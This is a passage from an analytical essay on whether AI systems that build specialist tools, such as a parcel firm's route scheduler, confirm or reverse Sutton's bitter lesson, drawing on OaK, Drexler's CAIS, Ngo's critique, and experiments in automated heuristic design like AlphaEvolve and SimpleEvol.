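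Sutton's proposed design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping. The agent's knowledge is its predictions of what will happen if it follows its options. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of an earlier talk, gives five steps by which the agent continually creates new abstractions. His lecture included a video of a baby playing with toys, and a rattle can illustrate how the steps could work.

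1. The agent constructs a feature, such as the presence of a rattling sound.
2. It sets itself a subtask based on the feature, which is to produce the sound again.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, such as shaking the toy until it rattles.
4. It learns a model of the option, including how long the shaking takes and what else it changes.
5. It plans with the model, and what it learns can lead to further features.

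The parcel firm's scheduler applies the same rules on its hundredth morning as on its first. But AlphaZero's trained network doesn't change during a match either. Requiring a system to keep learning while in use is therefore a stricter test than the one in Sutton's 2019 essay, and by itself it would rule out one of his favourite examples.

OaK also makes narrow tools. An option for shaking a rattle is a specialised solution that a general agent has learned and kept for later use, and an OaK agent would collect many of them. The scheduler differs from an option mainly in two ways. The firm chose its task, whereas an OaK agent would set its own subtasks, and nothing corrects the scheduler as conditions change. The firm could remove the second difference by having the model monitor deliveries and rewrite the rules when vans start to run late. The scheduler would then be the current state of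 a system that is still learning. If the model never revises the scheduler after writing it, Sutton's complaint about knowledge fixed at design time applies in full.

Sutton's older essay *Self Verification, The Key to AI* suggests a practical way to tell these cases apart. He argues that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only where it is able to check that knowledge without help. Otherwise a person has to check and repair it. For the scheduler, the test is who would find out that a bridge had closed. If a dispatcher has to notice and tell the model, the firm is still maintaining an expert system, even if the model programs it much faster than a person would.

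OaK does not yet provide evidence that learning at run time works better. It needs networks that can learn continually without losing what they already know, and Sutton said at MIT that the lack of such networks is the main reason he can't show large-scale examples.

### What would refute the reading

The vindication reading is useless for forecasting if no result could count against it. One defense of it has this flaw because it counts anything the general model builds as a success for learning. A neural network counts because it is trained, and ten thousand handwritten rules count because a learned model wrote them. By the same logic, evolution deserves the credit for MYCIN because it produced the engineers who built it.

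The reading is worth testing only if it predicts what happens as computation grows. It should predict that specialist systems improve when the builder gets more computation and depend less and less on what human experts add. At least four results would count against it.

1. **Experts remain decisive.** Researchers give a builder far more computation but withhold the experts' starting programs, rules and hints. The tools stop improving, while a few hours of expert advice still improves them every time.
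2. **Writing rules beats learning at equal cost.** Two teams receive the same data and computation. One runs AI engineers that write rules from what they already know, without searching over scored candidates. The other spends everything on search and learning. The first team wins, and its lead grows as both budgets grow.
3. **Better models don't build better tools.** Firms rebuild their specialist systems with each new general model, and the new versions perform no better than the old ones, although plenty of room for improvement remains.
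4. **Old tools keep their lead.** In a field where conditions keep changing, a rule-based system that people maintain by hand beats both the general models and the tools they build, through several generations of models.

The second result would be the most damaging because it would directly reverse Sutton's economic claim. The third would show that the general learner had stopped contributing, even if its tools were still worth buying.

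A single win for a specialist system would not refute the bitter lesson, because Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term. He could accept that a hand-written scheduler beats every general model this year. The test therefore needs a period fixed in advance, such as three generations of models or a hundredfold increase in computation. Otherwise, a defender can always say that the general method will win later, which is the weakness Nielsen found in Sutton's "ultimately".

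### A builder that learned from human writing

Unlike AlphaZero, the model that writes the scheduler learned from human text, which presumably includes a good deal about logistics. The scheduler's rules may come more from that text than from anything the model discovered. If so, the scheduler would encode human knowledge indirectly, through the model.

Anna Rogers develops this objection in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts). Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, and she says this leaves a loophole for training material made by other people. She thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled readers. A game program can generate as much data of uniform quality as needed by playing, but somebody has to write a text before a model can learn from it. She doesn't think text written by models solves the problem,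 because those models rely on the same human knowledge.

Rogers also sees knowledge engineering in the choice of training data, which developers now select to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to GOFAI, except that developers sample hundreds of examples for each pattern instead of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. In her view, scaling made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge and gave researchers less control over it.

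Sutton is divided on whether large language models follow the bitter lesson. He told Patel that they are clearly a way to use massive computation, "up to the limits of the Internet", but also a way to put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would put them on the losing side of another instance of the bitter lesson. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Javed added a test for synthetic data, asking who would generate it if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday.

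One reply comes from reinforcement learning. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton describes discovery as producing different options, evaluating them and keeping what works. He says that generative AI alone lacks the evaluation step, but he lists Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, among the systems capable of "true discovery", along with AlphaZero and the mathematics system AlphaProof. Tests can provide that step for code, which passes or fails them regardless of where the idea came from.

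The Context (2026) argues that these examples undercut Sutton's harsher remarks about language models, because the language model in such a system is a very powerful source of variation. That seems right, and it fits the scheduler well. The human text helps determine which drafts the model tries, last month's orders determine which survive, and the process keeps the finished program.

The reply works less well where tests are scarce. The Decoder leaves open how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests. People also build many of the tests. Rogers cites AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that current reinforcement learning on language models needs more knowledge engineering than the original training on text.

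In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later defended human data as a starting point. He borrowed Sutskever's comparison of this data to fossil fuel, which is finite but got civilisation from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman, so in his view the human data did no lasting harm. He also argued that reinforcement learning alone could not have taught a model to write whole applications, because the model needed some knowledge of how people write to get started.

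Suppose a program has 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, and only one sequence passes the test. Random guessing succeeds about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts, so the learner almost never receives a reward. If reading human code has taught the model to give each correct token a probability of 95%, it succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about once in 170 attempts. Real tasks have many correct answers, which improves the odds in both cases, but the gap remains enormous.

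The same arithmetic supports Rogers's argument. A test that reports only pass or fail supplies at most one bit per attempt. Patel makes a similar point about models that learn only from final outcomes, whose attempts may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Most of what the model knows about programming must therefore come from the text, and the tests mainly select among things the text already made likely.

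Her objection is strongest in fields where human practice is the subject, such as customer service or contract law, and these are the only fields where she claims that dependence on people is unavoidable. A van route is different, because the distance driven doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and a long enough search can find better routes than textbook methods do. Patel still expects Sutton to be right eventually. If language models reach AGI first, he writes, the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Schedulers written by today's models would then be like AlphaGo, able to beat people but beatable by a successor that learned without them.

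## Views that fit neither reading: direct use of general models, and lasting specialisation

Both readings assume that the parcel firm will keep using a scheduler, but they disagree about what its success shows. Some people expect the scheduler to disappear, because a general model will plan the routes directly each morning. Others expect specialist systems to last whether or not hand-engineering does, because a system that does one job has advantages over one that does many.

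### Letting the general model do the work

*The Bitter Lesson for Software* argues that software makes information flow through an organisation in fixed ways. A purchasing system sends every order through the same sequence of approval, invoice matching and payment. Git, a program that lets several people change the same code, imposes a routine of branching, reviewing and merging. Programmers could only build such software for work that fitted rigid data structures. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, can handle the work in its original, messier form. The essay therefore predicts that agents will compete with existing software before they compete with people.

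The result would be "agent software", a backbone of ordinary code that uses agents for most of the higher-level work. The parcel firm's scheduler needs a start and end time for each delivery window, so a customer who will be home "once the school run is over" has to pick a slot from a menu. A general model could read a message from her in those words, along with a driver's note about roadworks, and plan around both. As models improved, the firm could give them more of the job and delete more of its code.

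On the reversal reading, there will be far more engineered code, and on the vindication reading, there will be far more code that models have worked out and stored. If the direct-use view is right, there will be less room for such code, whether people or models write it.

Extending Sutton's lesson to all software relies on an analogy between the rules people wrote into chess programs and the rules of a business, which are only partly alike. Chess heuristics were guesses about what makes a position good, and search and learning found better ones. Some business rules are guesses too, such as allowing four minutes for every delivery. But a rule that two managers must approve any payment above £10,000 is a decision about who holds authority. A better model might apply that rule more intelligently, but more computation won't discover a more correct limit.

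The essay also makes a large concession by predicting that repeatable, easily measured components will remain in code, though models will probably optimise that code. Saving an edit to a shared document, for example, doesn't require an intelligent intermediary. The prediction is about infrastructure, but route planning is also repeated every morning, and distance is easy to measure. The scheduler could therefore remain as part of the agent software, with a general model reading the messages and the old program computing the routes.

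### Shrinking harnesses

The best evidence for the direct-use view comes from people who build harnesses, the code and instructions around a model that manage its memory, tools and steps. Raykar, in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, criticises programmers who write folders of instructions for a planner, a code reviewer and a tester, then make the model take on each role in turn. Such techniques helped weaker models, but Raykar thinks they now risk working against what the model learned in training, and advises developers to give the model an objective, some tools and a way to check its results.

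Coding assistants have already moved in this direction. Early ones split a company's code into chunks, converted each chunk into a list of numbers to find those that looked relevant to the programmer's request, and put them into the model's input before it started work. Newer assistants give the model a search command and let it decide what to look for. Raykar also reports that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 Codex, the standing instructions in its coding tool fell from about 300 lines to about 100.

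That shows a better model can make instructions redundant. It is weaker evidence about programs like the scheduler, which do a job themselves instead of telling a model how to do it.

Martin (2025) cites a rule from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI to add the structure that today's computation and data require, and remove it later because it will hold back further improvement. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) goes further and predicts that almost all harness code will be absorbed into the next generation of models. Its examples include rules for retrying failed steps, methods of compressing a long history to fit the model's input, and lists of permitted tools. Raykar would keep some of these because he thinks training won't supply retries and reliable execution, and has been slower to extend how much text a model can take in at once.

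*Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) describes the opposite habit. Whenever an agent makes a mistake, the engineer changes the harness so that the agent can't make that mistake again, and the harness becomes more restrictive over time. Whether this is wasted effort depends on what caused the mistake. A better model may not need the parcel firm's reminder to check the arithmetic, but every future model will need to get the depot gate's six o'clock closing time from somewhere.

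### What a fixed program still offers

Khattab (2025), in *On Engineering AI Systems that Endure The Bitter Lesson*, gives a good reason to doubt that general models will replace most software. He points out that the world already has eight billion general intelligences, and people still write programs because they want systems that are reliable, controllable and possible to reason about. Making a model more intelligent doesn't automatically give it these properties.

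A fixed scheduler returns the same routes for the same orders, unless its programmers built in randomness. The firm can test it on last month's orders, and if a driver complains about Tuesday's route, an engineer can run Tuesday again and find the rule responsible. A general model that plans from scratch gives the firm a new answer to check every morning. Khattab adds that providers sometimes change the model without changing its name, so a firm's results may change even if the firm alters nothing.

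Fixed programs can also be fast and cheap to run. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* notes that Stockfish, still unbeaten when the post appeared, runs on an iPhone, and argues that slightly less accuracy at a fraction of the cost is often the better choice. The size of the saving, and the point at which it covers the cost of building the program, vary widely from job to job.

Direct use and fixed programs overlap in practice. Raykar counts a model writing and running code, instead of calling specialised tools, as a step towards the bitter lesson. A model asked to plan today's routes may well write a small route-planning program, run it and throw it away. If the firm saves that program and reuses it tomorrow, it has a specialist system. The direct-use view is therefore strongest for jobs that differ each time, because a saved program would be little help.

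### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a world of lasting specialists in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), two months before Sutton published his essay. He argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself. He reasoned that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate AI research too. Research and development would then become a set of services, such as interpreting a client's request, proposing designs, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after use.

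Drexler called this arrangement comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Each service does a bounded task, but some services develop new ones, so together they can cover almost any task. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the role in CAIS that "general" plays in AGI. The collection as a whole is general, and its products include agents.

He gives several practical reasons to separate development from use. A translation system doesn't need to include the machinery that built it. Developers can use far more computation to build a system than anyone would use to run it once, and they can test a stable product before releasing it. They can also pool experience from many copies, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving each day.

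A service in Drexler's sense can have a narrow task and still use a great deal of knowledge. He thinks a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, all of it used only to translate. This makes his specialists very different from expert systems. He also defines a service by what it does and leaves open how it works inside, so his view doesn't depend on anyone writing rules. Both the scheduler and a neural network that planned the same routes would qualify as services.

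### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the idea with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he doubts that the services will stay competitive after that.

One reason is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He accepts that an AGI may have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because training has already found better internal structures than people have designed, which is the bitter lesson applied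 to the division of labour.

Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need the same faculties, combining those services in one system should be more efficient, especially if the system can pick up a new task quickly without retraining.

Large language models have largely borne out this second argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that he had envisioned a specialised system for each specialised service, but one technology turned out to provide translation, summaries, medical answers and code. He concedes that this significantly weakens his case that a general agent would be too complicated to build, though he doesn't consider it decisive.

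The economics are easy to see. Suppose that training a specialist from nothing costs s, and that there are n tasks. If a general model costs G to train and a to adapt to each task, the shared route is cheaper when

G + n · a < n · s

or, if a is less than s, when n > G / (s − a). With invented figures of £100 million for G, £1 million for s and £10,000 for a, the general model pays for itself after about a hundred tasks. The more tasks people want done, the harder it is to justify starting each one from nothing.

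But the same calculation still allows for specialists, since firms adapt the model to each task. Drexler points out that further training and task-specific instructions can make a general model more accurate, more reliable and cheaper to run in a particular role. He concludes that "generality facilitates specialization". His specialists now derive from a shared general model, which the 2019 report had not anticipated.

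Participants in the forum discussion *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagree about how much of Drexler's model still holds. One says the field could have produced a world of modular services but instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. Another replies that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was still a bounded service, and that workers with general abilities don't prevent a division of labour. A human assistant can do many kinds of work, yet companies still employ people in separate roles.

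That reply seems right about roles, but it doesn't show that each role needs a separate system. Ngo's point about tasks that don't divide also matters more for some jobs than others. The parcel firm can compute a van route separately from the rest of its work, but calming a customer whose wedding dress is late may require knowing the order history and the driver's location while responding tactfully.

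### Specialisation without domain knowledge

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a more recent case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The four authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. They want AI research to aim for systems that can quickly learn to exceed people at any useful task, and would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

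Part of their case rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂, it states that

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f ranges over every possible problem of a given size, m is the number of different candidates the algorithm has tried, and d is the list of their scores. The chance of producing any given list, added up over all problems, is the same for both algorithms. An algorithm can therefore do better than another on some problems only by doing worse on others, so it needs to suit the problems it will face.

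The theorem supports specialists less than it appears to. Almost all the problems it sums over have no pattern, and nobody wants them solved. The tasks people care about involve the same physical world and often the same language, so a model that learns one may get better at another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help.

Their argument from limited resources is more convincing. A system with fixed resources can devote them to one task or spread them over many, and unrelated tasks may need the same space in a network or require conflicting changes to its parameters. As they point out, some large models now send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. This is evidence that specialisation is useful, though it also shows that one general model can contain the specialists.

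Their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI used both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either task, unless it developed specialised parts.

Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with the bitter lesson. They expect domain knowledge to become less useful, but domain specialisation to remain useful. As computation grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. AlphaZero illustrates this distinction between hand-engineering and narrowness. AlphaFold illustrates it less well because its designers chose an architecture for the task, so we can't tell how much of its success came from their knowledge and how much from its focus.

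Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the claim that human intelligence is specialised. They argue that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Either side could be right about the parcel firm's case. A general system might be able to learn route planning but still need more computation than a specialist to do it.

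### Engineering the objective

Khattab advises engineers to specify what a system should achieve and leave the means to search and learning. He thinks Sutton is discussing how to maximise intelligence, whereas an engineer is trying to solve a particular problem. Search and learning may be the best methods, but someone still has to decide what to search for and what counts as success.

Khattab compares the bitter lesson to the programmer's warning against premature optimisation. His example is code that computes a square root by shifting bits in one old machine's number format. On a different machine, it may give wrong answers or run more slowly than the built-in instruction. A programmer who had simply called a square-root function would have benefited from every later improvement. Khattab's rule is to write at the highest level of abstraction that works, and to go lower only after showing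 that the higher level isn't good enough.

Many prompts, the written instructions given to a model, break this rule by mixing the task with tricks that happened to work on one model, such as promising it a $1,000 tip. Khattab recommends a specification that combines ordinary language, tests and code. The parcel firm could describe in English how to treat a customer who misses a delivery, use tests to score lateness and distance, and write code that restricts who can see customers' addresses. It could then change the model or the search method without working out again what the system is for. Khattab has an interest in this advice, since he develops DSPy, a programming framework built around it.

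Stating the objective is the difficult part. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in organisations, suggests that companies may not need to understand their own processes if they can define quality and give an AI enough examples. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* counters that most organisations struggle to define their goals, and that people will dispute any measure an organisation chooses and find ways to game it. Khattab's mixture of language, tests and code helps because it lets a firm state some requirements that it can't easily score, but it doesn't help when managers disagree about what they want.

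Khattab's position differs from the reversal reading because he asks people to supply purposes and constraints instead of techniques for solving the problem. On the vindication reading, the human contribution should shrink as computation grows, but Khattab expects a lasting need for people to say what they want, since models won't soon read specifications from their minds. His advice is compatible with more than one of the views below, because the system that a good specification produces to run each morning could be a fixed scheduler, a trained network or a general model with a few firm limits.

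| View | What does the work at run time | Where its knowledge came from | What happens when a better general model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversal reading** | An engineered system of rules and special cases | Domain knowledge that AI labour wrote into it | The model adds better rules more cheaply, and engineering remains the method |
| **Vindication reading** | A specialist system that stores a general learner's results | Search and learning by the general model | The model rebuilds the system, which improves and needs less help from experts |
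| **Direct use** | The general model, with some code for repeatable parts | The model's training, plus information it receives during the task | The firm switches to the new model and deletes code it no longer needs |
| **Lasting specialisation** | A system focused on one task, whether coded or learned | Development aimed at that task, often starting from a general model | The model helps to produce better specialists, which keep their advantage within their own tasks |

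## Does the knowledge in tools built by AI come from people or from search?

If the vindication reading is right, the parcel firm's schedulers should keep improving with stronger models and more search, even after the firm stops supplying its dispatchers' rules of thumb. If the schedulers improve mainly when a dispatcher explains something about the job, that would support the reversal reading.

The closest tests of this question are experiments in automated heuristic design. A heuristic is a rule that usually finds a good solution quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one, such as always driving to the nearest unvisited address. Experts used to write heuristics by hand, and language models can now write them as short programs.

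### How automated heuristic design works

A typical system runs a loop.

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a starting program and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores the result.
2. A language model reads the description together with some earlier programs and their scores, and proposes a new program.
3. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of training problems and scores it.
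4. The system keeps programs that score well and gives some of them back to the model as material for the next proposal.
5. The loop repeats until the budget runs out, and the person takes the best program.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, write the goal as finding the heuristic h with the highest value of

g(h) = E_{x ∈ D} [ −f(h(x)) ]

Here x is a problem from the training set D, h(x) is the solution that the heuristic produces, and f measures how bad that solution is. For the scheduler, x could be one day's orders and f the distance driven. The minus sign turns a shorter distance into a higher score.

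People can put knowledge into this loop by writing hints in the prompt, starting from a program that is already good, choosing D and f with care, or keeping most of the code fixed so that the model fills in only one part. We need to know which of these a given experiment used to tell the two readings apart.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the system that improved FM Logistic's routes, is the best-known example. A user defines the "What?" and the system works out the "How?" (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user must provide the evaluator. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a few one-line functions that return constants. The user may also add equations, code or research papers to the prompt.

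The clearest evidence that such a loop can discover things comes from mathematics. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a procedure that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. People could not have put those better answers into the prompt, because they were not yet known.

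People still decided how to pose each problem. AlphaEvolve can evolve an answer directly, a function that constructs the answer, or a search program that looks for it, and Novikov and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the problem. They suspect, for example, that constructor functions work better when the solution is highly symmetric. This is expert knowledge about how to find an answer, though it is very general.

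Stronger models also help. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of proposals from small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and its results improve as the underlying model improves. We would expect this if these systems vindicate the bitter lesson, but Anna Rogers's objection about human text still applies. A better model may need fewer attempts partly because it has learned more from what programmers have written. The two systems also differ in other ways, including how much feedback the model receives, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the reduction in attempts is due to the model.

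#### The data-centre heuristic

AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule addresses what VentureBeat calls "stranded resources", such as processors that no new job can use because their machine has run out of memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The evaluator was a data-centre simulator that used records of past workloads.

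Google DeepMind says readable code has operational advantages because it is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. A neural network trained to assign the jobs would be much harder to check line by line. The rule's form therefore reflects the preference for readable code that Pushmeet Kohli described, and is poor evidence that the rule's content came from people.

The data centres' simulator is a larger human contribution than the test for matrix multiplication, because engineers had to know a good deal about the machines to build it. But the simulator predicts what happens under any assignment of jobs and doesn't recommend one.

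#### Later results and how far the harness explains them

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve more recently improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and cut variant detection errors by 30%. Like the Borg figure, this is the company's own number, and the search began from a model that researchers had already developed.

Some applications depend more openly on experts. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed it up on Google's AI chips. A programmer first gives the system an example program, an evaluator and expert-guided instructions for the task. A gain here could come from the instructions, the search or both.

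The gains may also come from the harness around the model. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that demonstrations such as AlphaEvolve rely on heavily engineered harnesses built around particular models, which makes the model's own contribution hard to isolate. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so those results don't all depend on Google's particular harness. With equal budgets, it also outperformed two other open systems on 6 of 9 problems, which suggests that the design of the loop still matters.

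Xu and colleagues made the comparison cleaner by giving 17 models the same general harness. Each of their 36 tasks starts with a correct but slow or weak program, which the model has 2 to 12 hours to improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, averaged 0.68 over three runs per task, and the next-best model averaged 0.50. The best predictor of the final result was how persistently a model tested and revised its program, rather than the quality of its first attempt. A first attempt mostly reflects what a model already knows, so this suggests that the improvement came from search.

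### Heuristics for planning

*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports an experiment in which it is unusually clear what people contributed. In classical planning, a program knows the starting situation, the goal and the exact effect of every action, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner used greedy best-first search, which repeatedly explores from the situation that seems closest to the goal, according to a heuristic that estimates how many actions remain. General heuristics work for any planning problem but can be inaccurate. An expert can write a better one for a particular domain, such as stacking blocks, but this takes time.

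The researchers asked a language model for such a heuristic 25 times in each of eight domains. They ran all 25 candidates on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. They then tested it on 90 tasks, most of them much larger than the training tasks. In the block-stacking domain, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. The model never saw the scores, so this was a single round of proposing and selecting.

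| Planner and heuristic | Source of the heuristic | Test tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Pyperplan with no heuristic | None | 120 |
| Pyperplan with h-FF, a standard general heuristic | People | 243 |
| Pyperplan with DeepSeek V3's heuristics | Language model | 283 |
| Fast Downward with its best general heuristic | People | 324 |
| Fast Downward with heuristics learned for each domain | Statistical learning | 371 |
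| Pyperplan with DeepSeek R1's heuristics | Language model | 373 |

Pyperplan is a teaching program written in Python, while Fast Downward is a highly optimised planner written in C++, a much faster language. DeepSeek R1 (unrelated to the 1980s expert system R1) was therefore at a considerable disadvantage, but it solved 373 tasks, effectively tying with the best learning method, which solved 371. All the experiments together cost about $7 in model use.

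People supplied quite a lot. The prompt contained the formal rules of the domain, two example tasks, parts of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. It also included hand-written heuristics for two other domains as examples of good ones, but no advice on solving the target domain. People also wrote the planner, which guarantees that any plan it finds is valid, however bad the heuristic is.

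The Spanner domain shows what such advice might have added. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. The corridor is one-way in every task, but the formal rules don't specify this. DeepSeek R1 wrote a heuristic that computes shortest paths through any layout, and Corrêa and colleagues think it could have written a simpler one had it known the corridor was always one-way. A person could have told it this in a sentence. Even without this advice, its heuristic solved 70 of the 90 tasks, while the general heuristics in the comparison each solved 30.

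Changing the model made a large difference. DeepSeek R1 uses the same base model as DeepSeek V3 but had further reinforcement learning to reason at length, and its heuristics solved 90 more tasks. More human text is unlikely to explain that gain. Asking for more candidates helped less. Most of the benefit came with the first five, and raising the number to 100 in two difficult domains made little difference, so repeated sampling without feedback seems to stop helping quickly.

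The results also varied a lot between domains. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and the best general heuristic solved 14. In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, they solved 30 and 43. A firm with a problem like these would still do better with a heuristic that people designed for planning in general.

The models had probably read about some of these domains, since block-stacking is a standard textbook example. Corrêa and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 didn't use the well-known strategy of taking every stack apart and rebuilding it. Its heuristic for stacking blocks is

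h(s) = Σ_A (1 + 2 · b(A))

where the sum runs over the misplaced blocks A, and b(A) is the number of blocks on top of A. This is some evidence against copying, but not much, because counting misplaced pieces is a familiar idea too.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar method to problems that involve quantities such as fuel. The method aims to remove the need for heuristics designed by experts, and in many cases it matched the leading planners for such problems. The task still has to be written in the programming language Rust, so people still supply the formal description of the problem unless a model can do that too.

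### Removing the human-designed search

*SimpleEvol* tries to remove human-designed structure from the search. Many systems for heuristic design prescribe how the model searches. They maintain a population of programs and have the model combine two, make a small change to one, or write a reflection on past failures. Zhu and colleagues suspected that these instructions hold strong models back. Their system keeps a single line of development. The model proposes a heuristic, sees its score, running time and any error messages, and proposes another. Every few rounds, the system compresses the history into notes.

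They measure how much human design a system contains with an index,

AHI = M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q)

where M counts the components that decide which program goes to the model next, K counts the different kinds of request the system makes to the model, and Q is the average number of requests in a run. They then measure how well each system uses a better model. Let I be a model's score on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, measured relative to the weakest model. Let P be 1 divided by the average gap between the heuristic's solutions and a reference solution. The slope of the line that best fits P against I is the system's "intelligence conversion efficiency", or ICE. A steeper slope means that a better model brings a larger improvement.

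Zhu and colleagues tested ten models on three problems, with up to 820 heuristics in each run. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The vehicle routing problem asks for several routes, each with limited capacity, as in the parcel firm example. The last two columns of the table below show average results on problems with 50, 100 and 200 locations for GPT-5-mini, the strongest reasoning model they used.

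| System | Human design (AHI) | ICE, salesman | ICE, vehicles | Gap with GPT-5-mini, salesman | Gap with GPT-5-mini, vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 | 10.0% | 3.6% |

On both problems, the less human design a system contained, the more it gained from better models. On the third problem, scheduling jobs in a factory, SimpleEvol again had the highest ICE. Because these results compare trends, they support the vindication reading more strongly than single wins would.

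The size of the effect is less certain. Zhu and colleagues devised both measures and the winning system, and the table compares only four systems. Dividing 1 by the gap also magnifies small differences when the gap is small. SimpleEvol's ICE on vehicle routing is three times ReEvo's, but with GPT-5-mini their routes differ by less than one percentage point.

Some human design also helped. When the researchers stopped reminding the model of the best heuristic so far, the gap rose from 10.0% to 14.6% on 50-city tours and from 3.1% to 11.5% on 50-stop vehicle routes. Removing the notes also worsened the results. They ran these tests with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that may need more help than a strong one.

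SimpleEvol removes human ideas about how to search for programs but keeps human ideas about routing. On the travelling salesman problem, the model could write only the rule that picks the next city. On vehicle routing, its program fed into ant colony optimisation, a method designed by researchers in which simulated ants reinforce good routes. At 200 cities, GPT-5-mini's best rule for the salesman problem produced tours 9.5% longer than the reference tours, which came from LKH-3, a solver built by people. Much of that gap may come from limiting the model to this kind of rule rather than from the model itself, because a program that picks one city at a time can't go back and repair an early mistake.

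With weak models, success can depend almost entirely on hand-built structure. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) combines a 32-billion-parameter language model with methods from decades of research on generating programs from logic. The system abandons a half-written program as soon as no ending could make it correct, and avoids writing the same program in different forms. It solved 30 of 32 tasks, while the model alone solved none and the best version without a language model solved 22.

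These results are compatible with SimpleEvol's, because Egolf and Tripakis set out to extend small models that people can run themselves, and say they aren't competing with the strongest models. Their structure is also general knowledge about programs. The knowledge specific to each task was in its logical specification, which they assume somebody has already written.

### Ideas from the scientific literature

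*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes software for scientists. ERA combines a language model with tree search to maximise a quality score, such as the accuracy of a forecast. The search branches out from promising programs and returns to earlier ones when a branch stops improving. ERA wrote expert-level software for analysing geographical data, predicting neuron activity in zebrafish and calculating integrals.

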